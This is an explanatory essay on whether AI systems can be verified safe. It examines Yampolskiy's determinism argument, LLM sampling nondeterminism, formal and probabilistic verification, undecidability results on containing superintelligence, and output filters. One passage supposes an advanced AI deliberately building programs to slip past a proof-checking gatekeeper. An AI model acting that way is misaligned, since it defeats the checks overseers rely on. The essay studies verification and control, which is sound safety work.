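# Can non-deterministic AI systems be verified to be safe, and can deterministic systems be shown to be superintelligent in novel domains?

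## What does the argument claim?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Part of the field deals with verification, or how to establish, before relying on a system, that it will behave acceptably. Engineers can sometimes prove this mathematically for small programs, but for large AI systems they mostly run tests. Researchers disagree about whether either method could ever be enough for a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

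In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, drawing on impossibility results from about a dozen fields, from control theory to physics. Roughly, a deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, while a non-deterministic one can give different outputs. Yampolskiy concludes that "non-deterministic systems can't be shown to always be 100% safe" and that "deterministic systems can't be shown to be superintelligent in practice", because "such architectures are inadequate in novel domains". If both claims are true, no system can be shown to be both safe and superintelligent.

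### The sentence in its context

In the paper's next sentence, Yampolskiy writes that if a system is "not algorithmic, like a neural network", then "by definition you don't control it". Neural networks are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process adjusts to fit data. Taken literally, the claim that they are not algorithmic is wrong, because a computer running a neural network carries out an algorithm, a very long list of multiplications and additions. Yampolskiy presumably means that no person wrote the rules the network follows.

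Much earlier, while listing kinds of control problem, he divides narrow AI (systems built for one task) into static systems and systems that learn. He adds in parentheses that one could instead divide it into deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and that controlling the deterministic kind is "a much easier and theoretically solvable problem". His easy case is a static program that plays tic-tac-toe. Anyone can verify it from its source code, and he calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

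The tic-tac-toe example doesn't show that determinism is what makes a system verifiable. A program of this sort has no randomness, but it also follows rules written by people and is tiny, and any of these features might be what makes it verifiable. Nine squares, each empty or holding an X or an O, allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and a computer can check all of them in an instant. Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy gives size as the reason, saying that narrow systems can be made safe because "they represent a finite space of choices", which has nothing to do with determinism. He also states the dilemma once without mentioning determinism, as a choice between unrestricted intelligence, which people can't control, and restricted intelligence, which "can't outperform". This is one form of his general view that capability and control trade off.

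The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), kept the sentence from the early draft almost word for word, with "can't" changed to "cannot". It also kept the remark about neural networks, the parenthesis and the tic-tac-toe program.

### The argument step by step

Spelled out, with the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Every AI system is either deterministic or non-deterministic.
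2. Nobody can show that a non-deterministic system is always 100% safe.
3. Deterministic systems are inadequate in novel domains.
4. A superintelligence has to do well in novel domains.
5. So nobody can show that a deterministic system is superintelligent (from 3 and 4).
6. So nobody can show that any system is both always 100% safe and superintelligent (from 1, 2 and 5).

Under the argument's premises, any non-deterministic system lacks a demonstration of safety and any deterministic system lacks a demonstration of superintelligence, so no system has both. The logic holds as long as each term keeps the same meaning throughout, so a critic has to reject a premise or show that a term changes meaning.

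The conclusion is about what people can show, which is weaker than a claim about what can exist. A safe superintelligence might exist even if nobody could show that it is safe. Yampolskiy holds the stronger view, and writes a few lines earlier that "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist", but the two-part sentence doesn't establish it. The capability claim, by contrast, is about what a system can do. If step 3 is true and deterministic systems are "inadequate", then they aren't superintelligent, and there is no superintelligence to show.

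Yampolskiy supports the safety claim with long passages arguing that nobody can fully verify software or predict a superintelligence, but he offers no separate proof of the capability claim. The closest he comes is quoting the computer scientist Leslie Valiant on brittleness, the tendency of programmed reasoning to break down when statements that each looked reasonable to the programmer combine in ways nobody planned. Valiant thinks brittleness is inevitable in any system that people program for a "theoryless" domain, one for which no good theory exists, whether the system reasons by logic or by probability. His objection is to people writing the knowledge in by hand, so it would apply equally to a hand-written program that made random choices.

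Yampolskiy has since argued for the safety part of the argument without mentioning determinism. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions voiced on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two doctoral students who checked a sample of 200 extracted arguments accepted 196 without reservation. In the argument extracted from his appearance, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. He also argues that formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that rewrites itself, and that such a system could always store part of its code elsewhere. None of the eight premises depends on randomness, since bugs and self-modification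 are just as much of a problem in a deterministic program.

### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Standards bodies define "deterministic" by repeatability. ISO/IEC (2020), in guidelines on testing AI-based systems, call a system deterministic if the same inputs and the same starting state always lead to the same outputs and final state. BSI (2024), the British standards body, calls a system non-deterministic if identical inputs can produce different outputs while it is working as designed. The starting state matters because most programs that seem to choose at random compute their choices from a starting number, the seed, and anyone who fixes the seed makes those choices repeatable. Variation can also come from conditions the designer did not fix, such as the order in which parallel processors finish.

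In looser use, "deterministic" means that people wrote the system's behaviour down as explicit rules. *Is AI Really Non-Deterministic?* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls expert systems "fundamentally deterministic" because they follow handcrafted rules, such as a decision tree that calculates someone's tax from filing status and exemptions. Sunawi's glossary entry *Deterministic* mixes the two senses. It defines the term as same input, same output, but illustrates it with a hand-written grammar rule that anyone can read in advance, which it contrasts with a language model. The senses are easy to confuse because the AI most people know is both learned and random. The British government's guidance *AI Insights* (2025), for example, describes generative AI as probabilistic models that learn from large amounts of data.

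The two properties come apart, though, and all four combinations exist:

| | Same input, same output | Output can vary |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the rules** | A tax calculator | A tic-tac-toe program that picks at random among equally good moves |
| **Learned from data** | A trained image classifier with fixed weights, computing the same way each time | A chatbot that samples each next word |

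Most of the evidence suggests that Yampolskiy uses "deterministic" to mean rule-based. His example of something "not algorithmic" is a neural network, and Valiant's complaint is about programming. In another paper Yampolskiy contrasts expert systems, which people designed explicitly and could easily understand, with deep neural networks, which are opaque but "extremely capable both with respect to results and learning of new domains". This is nearly the same contrast as in the two-part sentence, but without the word "deterministic". When his book on uncontrollable AI came out in 2024, he told Courthouse News that "we don't program AI", that it learns from data, and that nobody really knows how it will act in novel situations. The plain meaning of "deterministic" counts against this reading, as does a passage he quotes in support of the safety claim, which describes the behaviour of a general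 AI in a partly random environment as "not fully determined by its design and initial state".

The argument's strength depends on what "deterministic" means. If it means rule-based throughout, the argument is coherent. It claims that hand-written rules don't extend to novel domains and that nobody can show a learned system is safe, but the safety claim is then about learning rather than randomness. If the word means repeatable throughout, the capability claim looks much weaker, because a trained network keeps everything it has learned when its operator fixes the seed. If the safety claim is about randomness and the capability claim is about rules, the argument doesn't cover systems that are neither random nor rule-based, such as the image classifier in the table or a far more capable system of the same type. It is safest to use "deterministic" only for repeatable systems and "rule-based"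 for the other sense.

### What would count as showing it?

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, for instance that a lift must never move with its doors open. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated range. For the lift, an engineer would prove that no sequence of button presses, even one nobody has tried, can result in the lift moving with its doors open. The proof needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, which here might include the assumption that the motion sensor reads correctly.

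Programs can do much of this work. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as true, though it may fail to confirm some true ones. A *proof checker*, such as the kernel of the proof system Lean, is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, regardless of who or what wrote it. For example, it will accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even if the proof uses 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), but not if it relies on a handful of examples.

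*Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing what happens with what should happen. Carnegie Mellon University's *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016) notes that many developers assume the same test will always give the same result, and warns that where this assumption fails, bugs become rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce. A lift that opens its doors mid-journey once in ten thousand rides will probably pass a morning of tests. A *statistical guarantee* bounds how often a system fails, with stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Suppose inspectors watch 3,000 rides, drawn independently from ordinary use, and see no failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, they would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This bound holds only while future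 rides resemble the ones they watched.

A chess engine that beats every human is superhuman at chess but not superintelligent, because chess is only one domain. A *novel domain* is a kind of task that neither the designers nor the training data prepared the system for. For a program that has learned only from chess games, diagnosing a rash is a novel domain, but an unusual opening is just an unfamiliar input. Yampolskiy uses the phrase "novel domain" without defining it.

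"Shown" can mean proved, estimated statistically or demonstrated by results, and the two claims use different standards. The safety claim uses the words "always" and "100%", so it requires proof, and statistical evidence could never be enough. Yampolskiy accepts that people might get as far as "a probabilistically safe system". The capability claim uses the words "in practice", so the natural test is results. People know without a proof that chess engines are superhuman, because the engines win. Mixing standards makes the conclusion more modest than it sounds, though it isn't a fallacy. Even if every step were right, there could still be a system with demonstrated superintelligence and strong statistical evidence of safety.

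"100% safe" also covers far more than any single proof does. A proof about the lift's doors leaves out the cable and the risk of fire. Someone could precisely specify, and perhaps prove, that an AI system "never sends a file outside this network", but "never harms anyone" is a claim about all behaviour in all circumstances and has no agreed specification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a related theorem that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases are complex enough, though a certificate tailored to an individual case remains possible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the doubt to the AI systems that would do the verifying.

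Yampolskiy sometimes applies an even stricter standard. He quotes the writer Luke Muehlhauser's point that nobody can be completely certain a formal proof contains no errors, and adds that any program can have bugs, be hacked or run on hardware that fails. By that standard the tic-tac-toe program isn't 100% safe either, since its computer can fail, yet he calls it safe in every sense. No program can meet the strictest standard, whether or not it is deterministic. The safety claim is distinctive only under the standard he applies to tic-tac-toe, which is a proof that a program meets a stated specification for every input. It then amounts to the claim that randomness or learning makes such a proof impossible.

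## Does randomness prevent a proof of safety?

In a language model, the learned part of the program is separate from the random part. The model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. This calculation is fixed, because training set the network's numbers and using the model doesn't change them. Separate, much simpler code, called the *sampler*, then picks one token at random according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The network repeats the calculation on the longer text.

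Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. The sampler computes a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from its seed, and picks "Paris" if the number is below 0.97. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token and needs no random number. The deliberate randomness comes from a few lines of code in the sampler, so an operator can switch it off without changing the network, which contains everything the model has learned.

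### Why identical requests get different answers

Even at temperature 0, chatbots often answer the same question in different ways because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which gives the example of eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them by computer in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

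Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of additions varies mainly with the size of the *batch*, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. Many engineers had thought the main cause was that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. But when the lab's researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was the same to the last bit. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a row of four numbers. In a small batch, a GPU may split the row between two of its processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a larger batch, each processor has whole rows to work on, so it adds the four numbers one after another. The totals can differ in their last digits, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how such differences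 build up from layer to layer and token to token until one changes a word.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other 8 with "New York City".

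Whether this server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. The same batches always give the same results, so someone with a record of every batch could reproduce every answer. A single user sees only their own requests, and for that user the same request can give different answers.

The researchers then rewrote the routines to add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They took 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 after the company improved one routine.

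Other developers soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode for SGLang, a rival to vLLM, later the same month. vLLM now has its own repeatable mode, still in beta, which also works when the model picks words at random. The example on vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* sets the temperature to 0.7 and the seed to 42, and the output should then be the same every time. Zhao and colleagues found that routines of this kind can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. They also found a faster method, which keeps the fast routines and pads the batch to a constant size while the model is writing its answer. It handled between 15% and 324% more work than the slower routines. Their guarantee of identical output holds only while the hardware and software stay the same.

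Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang and found that on one small model, Gemma3-4B, all four configurations produced mismatches in every kind of test. They then built their own engine and gave a machine-checked proof that, when it runs, the same model, settings, prompt and sampler state always lead to exactly the same scores and tokens, however the server groups, splits or stores its work. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Software that runs learned, sampling language models has therefore already been the subject of a formal proof, but the proof establishes repeatability, not safety.

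### What repeatability is worth

A system can be repeatable and still be bad. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine would fully meet their definition if it gave every token a score of zero and always output the same token.

Fixing the random seed and the order of arithmetic makes a model's output repeatable, but it doesn't change the model's weights or the probabilities it computes. Suppose that, for each of a million prompts, a model gives dangerous instructions in one sample out of 1,000. If its operator assigns each prompt its own fixed seed, each prompt will get the dangerous answer either every time or never. About 1,000 prompts will get it every time, so the average risk is the same as before, and nobody can tell which prompts those are without running them.

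Making a model deterministic also doesn't make its behavior easier to predict. Someone still has to run it to find out how it responds to a new prompt, and changing even a comma makes a new prompt. Repeatability mostly helps after the model has been run. An engineer can replay a failure to look for its cause, and a model that has passed a test will pass it again on that exact input.

Mathematically, a model that samples its output is a deterministic function of two inputs, the prompt and the random seed. A proof that no seed leads to a forbidden output is therefore a proof about a deterministic program with one extra input. If the seed is fixed, the proof has to cover only that seed, but it must still cover every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

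### Proofs that hold on every run

Computer scientists have been proving properties of non-deterministic programs for half a century. The classic source, Edsger Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), introduced a notation in which each possible action has a condition, its *guard*, that must hold before the computer may take the action. When several guards hold at once, the program leaves open which action comes next. Dijkstra's simplest example finds the larger of two numbers x and y. The program may return x if x ≥ y, and it may return y if y ≥ x. When the two are equal, it may return either, and both answers are correct.

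To prove that such a choice always ends in a state that meets some requirement R, one has to show that at least one guard holds, so that the program doesn't get stuck, and that *every* action whose guard holds leads to R. Dijkstra writes wp(S, R), for "weakest precondition", for the exact condition under which a program S is certain to finish with R true. For a choice between actions S₁ to Sₙ with guards B₁ to Bₙ, the rule is:

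wp(choice, R) = (B₁ or … or Bₙ) and, for every i, (Bᵢ ⇒ wp(Sᵢ, R))

The rule doesn't depend on how the computer chooses, or on how likely each choice is.

For programs that repeat, Dijkstra's method needs an *invariant*, a statement that every step keeps true, and a whole number that every step reduces but can't fall below zero. Another of his programs sorts four numbers by swapping any two neighbours that are out of order, and the computer may make the swaps in any sequence. The invariant is that the program still has the same four numbers. The whole number is the count of pairs that are out of order, which each swap reduces by one. Four numbers form six pairs, so the program stops after at most six swaps. It can stop only when no neighbours are out of order, so the numbers are then sorted. This proof covers every sequence of swaps without listing them.

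A random walk shows the same thing for a system that never stops. A walker stands on one of the positions 0 to 10 and tosses a coin before each step to decide between left and right, except at 0 and 10, where its program allows only the step inwards. The specification is that the walker never leaves the range, and the invariant is that its position is between 0 and 10. It starts inside the range. From any position between 1 and 9, one step either way stays inside, and from each end the only allowed step leads inwards. Checking these 20 moves proves that the specification holds after any number of steps. Checking the runs one at a time would mean going through more than 10²⁸ of them for just the first 100 steps from position 5.

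The barrier makes this walker safe, and the proof is complete even though nobody can say where the walker will be after 100 steps. A deterministic walker that always steps right and has no barrier is entirely predictable, but from position 5 it leaves the range on its sixth step.

Dijkstra's rules also show that non-determinism prevents a proof of *which* permitted outcome will occur, but a safety specification usually requires only that the outcome be a permitted one. If a deterministic program is certain to end in one of two states, P or Q, then either it is certain to end in P or it is certain to end in Q. This doesn't hold for non-deterministic programs. A coin toss is certain to give heads or tails, but neither result is certain.

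Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligence would be unpredictable, meaning that people could not "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" it will take. He says that anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out a proof of safety. An engineer can prove that a lift never moves with its doors open without knowing which floor it will visit next.

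Dijkstra had found non-deterministic programs hard to take seriously. He had worked mainly on machines with little built-in error checking, so when a program behaved differently on two runs, the cause was very probably a hardware fault. But he thought he could never have discovered his method if he had insisted on deterministic programs.

Language models allow at least some proofs of this sort. If the sampler sets a token's probability to zero before every draw, the model never emits that token, whatever its network has learned and whatever the seed. The zero probability plays the same role as the walker's barrier. Such a proof rules out little harm, because few harms correspond to a single token and a model can express the same idea in many ways. The difficulty is in writing the specification, and it would be just as great at temperature 0.

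### Bounding the chance of failure

Many useful random systems can fail on some runs. No one can prove that such a system is always safe, because that is false, but people can try to prove that failure is unlikely.

Small risks add up quickly over a long run. If a system has an independent 1% chance of failing at each step, its chance of failing at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the steps are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 1%, when failures always happen together, to 100%, when no two happen in the same run. At a risk of one in a trillion per step, a system that takes a billion independent steps a second reaches the same 63% in about 17 minutes.

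This seems to favour Yampolskiy, since any constant risk leads to failure sooner or later. But failure isn't inevitable if designers can keep lowering the risk fast enough. If the chance of failure is at most 1% at the first step, 0.5% at the second, 0.25% at the third and so on, the total chance stays below 2% however long the system runs, whether or not the steps are independent.

For systems whose risk depends on what has already happened, the standard tool is a *Markov chain*, a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. If we change the walk so that it ends at either 0 (home) or 10 (a cliff), we can calculate the probability f(i) of reaching the cliff from position i without simulating any walks. Since the next step is equally likely to go either way, f(i) = ½f(i − 1) + ½f(i + 1), with f(0) = 0 and f(10) = 1. The only solution is f(i) = i/10, so a walker who starts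 at 3 has exactly a 30% probability of going over the cliff.

A *probabilistic model checker* is a program that sets up and solves equations like these for much larger models. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique back to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to show that randomised algorithms were correct. A typical specification is that the probability of a server taking more than a second to respond is at most 0.02. One team analysed the Bluetooth protocol using models with more than 10¹⁰ states. Another checked two airbag designs against safety standards and identified the precise causes of the violations.

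Some choices, such as an attacker's next move, don't have a known probability. Model checkers can represent these alongside random steps in a *Markov decision process* and compute the worst case over every way of making the choices. All such results depend on the model's accuracy. If the engineers have underestimated how often a sensor fails, the calculated risk will be too low.

This last problem is smaller with language models, because the network computes the probability of each next token, so nobody has to estimate it. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, treat each stretch of text as a state and each possible next token as a move. Their main example is a small model with a 53-token vocabulary that plans the sequence of factory operations needed to make a part. The tree of possible texts is too big to check in full,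 so they leave out tokens with a probability below 0.5%, along with very improbable paths, and add up the probability they have dropped. The true probability of a well-formed plan is then at least the probability they have verified, and at most that plus the dropped probability. For the version trained on the most data, the average probability is between 97.4% and 100%.

The method found risks that ordinary testing had missed. A version trained on only 15% of the data got every test item right when it always took the most probable token. But it assigned more than 9% of its probability to continuations that it could produce only when sampling. Some of these may be good plans, since the 9% covers whatever the analysis couldn't confirm was good. A search for bad plans has the same limit. Any bad plan it finds is real, but finding none doesn't prove that there are none, because one might be among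 the dropped texts.

Randomness makes this kind of proof require more computation. At temperature 0 each prompt leads to a single text, while sampling can produce a tree of possible texts. Spieker and colleagues also analysed a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas, and allowed it at most 20 tokens. The average tree for one prompt had 13,150 states and took about eight minutes to build. A chatbot's answers are far longer and its vocabulary is far larger. The team's earlier paper, *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), analysed Llama, Gemma and other language models by considering only the few most probable tokens at each step. Such results are exact for a chatbot only if its operator restricts the sampler in the same way.

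### When randomness makes the guarantee possible

Cryptography needs large prime numbers, and the *Miller–Rabin test* is a fast randomized way to check whether a number n is prime. It draws a random number b below n and uses it in a short calculation that can prove n is composite, meaning not prime. If the calculation proves this, b is called a *witness*. Rabin (1980) proved in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the possible values of b are witnesses. One round therefore misses a composite number with a probability of at most 1/4, and k independent rounds all miss it with a probability of at most 4⁻ᵏ. For 20 rounds this is about 9 × 10⁻¹³, or less than one in a trillion. The test never mistakes a prime for a composite number, because a witness proves that n is composite.

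Rabin's figure bounds how often the procedure gives a wrong answer. He was careful not to call a particular number prime with a probability of 99.9999999999%, since a number is either prime or it isn't. The bound holds for each number separately, so it requires no assumption about which numbers people will test. This makes it stronger than the inspectors' estimate from 3,000 lift rides, which held only while future rides resembled past ones. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, calculate probabilities for deterministic networks from an assumed distribution of inputs, so their results describe the average case. Rabin's bound covers the worst case, and the only randomness in it comes from the program's own draws.

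Gary Miller's earlier version of the test was deterministic, but it relied on the extended Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody had proved when Rabin wrote. Rabin's random version was faster and didn't need the conjecture.

Fixing the seed of the random test would weaken it. Suppose a programmer fixes it so that the test always draws b = 2. 2,047 is composite (23 × 89), but 2 is not a witness, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 2,047. The test therefore calls 2,047 prime every time, however many rounds it runs. With fresh draws, each round has at least a 75% chance of finding a witness. Longer fixed lists also miss some composites, and someone who knows the list can look for them.

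Rabin's proof assumes that the draws are random and that the computer works correctly. He noted that with 30 rounds the error rate is below one in a billion billion, which seemed small compared with the rate at which real machines make mistakes. A deterministic test would run on the same machines, so those mistakes could affect it too.

### The safety claim read literally

If Yampolskiy means that no non-deterministic system can be proved to always be safe, where "safe" means meeting a stated specification, then the claim is false. The walker inside its barrier and a sampler that blocks a token are both counterexamples. If he means only that some non-deterministic systems cannot be proved safe, he is right, but the same is true of some deterministic systems, so the claim gives no reason to treat the two kinds differently.

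An operator can make a chatbot deterministic by fixing its random seed and its order of arithmetic, which slows it somewhat. Taken literally, the claim about non-deterministic systems then no longer applies to the chatbot, although its network is the same and nobody has learned anything about its safety.

Yampolskiy could reply that the randomness that matters is in the world, since even a deterministic system acts in surroundings that nobody fully controls. A proof can deal with this as Dijkstra dealt with open choices, by covering everything the surroundings might do. The proof then depends on a world model that includes everything important. That is a demanding condition, but a proof about a deterministic system in the same surroundings has to meet it too.

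The claim that safety can't be proved is much more plausible for learned systems than for non-deterministic systems in general. Even at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from sampling, a large network has billions of parameters that no person chose, it accepts more prompts than anyone could check, and "never harms anyone" has no precise specification to check the network against.

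## Do undecidability theorems rule out a proof of safety?

Yampolskiy and several other researchers also defend the safety claim with results from computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and can't do. A yes-or-no question about programs is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. "Will this program ever harm anyone?" is undecidable, and some researchers conclude from this that nobody could prove an advanced AI system safe.

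### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no algorithm can always tell which will happen. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a short version of the proof:

1. Suppose there is a program D that takes the text of any program, and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program would halt on that input.
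2. Use D to write another program, G. Given the text of a program, G runs D to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input. If D's answer is yes, G loops forever. If the answer is no, G halts.
3. Now run G on its own text. If D reports that G halts, G loops forever. If D reports that G loops forever, G halts. D is wrong either way.
4. So D can't exist.

A program can take its own text as input. For example, a word counter can count the words in its own source code.

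Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. Running a program can't show that it never halts, because however long it has run, it might still stop at the next step. But people can prove that many particular programs never halt, such as one whose only instruction is to repeat itself.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which are easy to answer.

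The proof is a *reduction*, meaning it turns an algorithm for the new question into an algorithm for the halting question. Suppose someone had an algorithm that determines whether any given program doubles numbers. To find out whether some program M halts on an input w, they could write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then doubles the number its user typed in. If M halts, the new program doubles every number. If M doesn't halt, the new program never doubles anything. Using the algorithm to check whether the new program doubles numbers would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other properties, with a different task in place of doubling.

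All the programs in these proofs are deterministic, so the theorems give no reason to think that deterministic systems are easier to verify than random ones. Adding randomness to the checker doesn't help. Pérez-Acle points out that if a checker used coin flips and was right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, someone could turn it into a deterministic checker, which the theorems rule out.

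### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI safety. They imagine an algorithm, Harm(R, D), that always decides correctly whether running a program R on an input D would harm humans. A second algorithm, Control, would block R if Harm returned yes and run it otherwise.

They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, and afterwards runs a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I. Applying the Harm algorithm to HaltHarm would determine whether T halts on I, for any T and I. No algorithm can do that, so Harm can't exist.

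Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. They think formal verification is useless here because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling.

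They also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence itself, and infer that people might not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This would undermine both halves of Yampolskiy's argument, for deterministic and non-deterministic systems alike. But the inference doesn't follow, because people can know that a particular program has a property even when no algorithm can decide it for every program. For example, playing chess better than any human is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so no algorithm can decide it for every program, yet people know that today's chess engines have it.

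### All programs and one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made a similar point soon after the paper came out. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is easy to predict. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about the particular program they are about to run. CSER compares this with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every statement.

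Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, so they assumed that a superintelligence can run arbitrary programs. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

I think CSER could have gone further, because running arbitrary programs is not enough to make safety undecidable. -- 

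The undecidability proof also assumes that those programs can perform a harmful operation. An interpreter is a program that runs whatever code its user types in. If its language has no instruction for sending data over a network, an engineer can go through the instructions one by one and prove that no code it runs will send anything, even though no algorithm can always tell whether that code will halt. The missing instruction works like the barrier that kept the random walker in range. Real harms are much harder to remove than one instruction, but the difficulty is in specifying them.

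Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, note that such proofs usually rest on an invariant, as the proof for the walker did. The theorems do mean that the search for a proof may fail, and that no rule can determine in every case when to give up.

Any given checker will also fail to verify some safe programs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It keeps the safe shut forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every feasible test.

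His other example works against any sound checker. The program searches for a certificate from the checker that the program itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be false. A sound checker therefore never certifies the program, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. Anyone who trusts the checker can see from this argument that the program is safe, but the checker can't certify it.

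These programs are a problem for a gatekeeper who must judge every program correctly, but much less of a problem for one who may refuse any program that lacks a proof. Such a gatekeeper turns away some safe programs but, if the proof checker is sound, never admits an unsafe one. How serious a drawback this is depends on how often useful programs lack proofs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty was rare except in programs built to cause it. Small random programs are a poor guide to advanced AI, though, and an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper might deliberately build a program that causes the difficulty.

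### Finite computers

Strictly speaking, the halting theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If a deterministic program on such a machine, with a fixed input, hasn't misbehaved after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Running the program for 2ᵐ steps would therefore show whether it is safe on that input.

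This is impractical, because one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. Pérez-Acle also proves that no shortcut works in every case. Suppose a checker always decides correctly whether a program will open the safe within T steps. Someone can write a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finished early, the program would have time to make the prediction false, so the checker must take roughly T steps. A faster checker must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

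Declining to answer is acceptable if engineers can redesign the program until a proof succeeds. The proof for the walker was short because it could use the program's simple structure.

### Building from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. They focus on halting. A layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always finishes, and so does a network with finitely many such layers.

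Suppose also that someone has written a *judge*, a program that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If inputs are L bits long, a computer could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge to each result. That would take far too long, so Melo and colleagues propose a filter that runs the judge on every output before the system releases it and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. Every output the system releases then passes the judge's check, whatever the network has learned.

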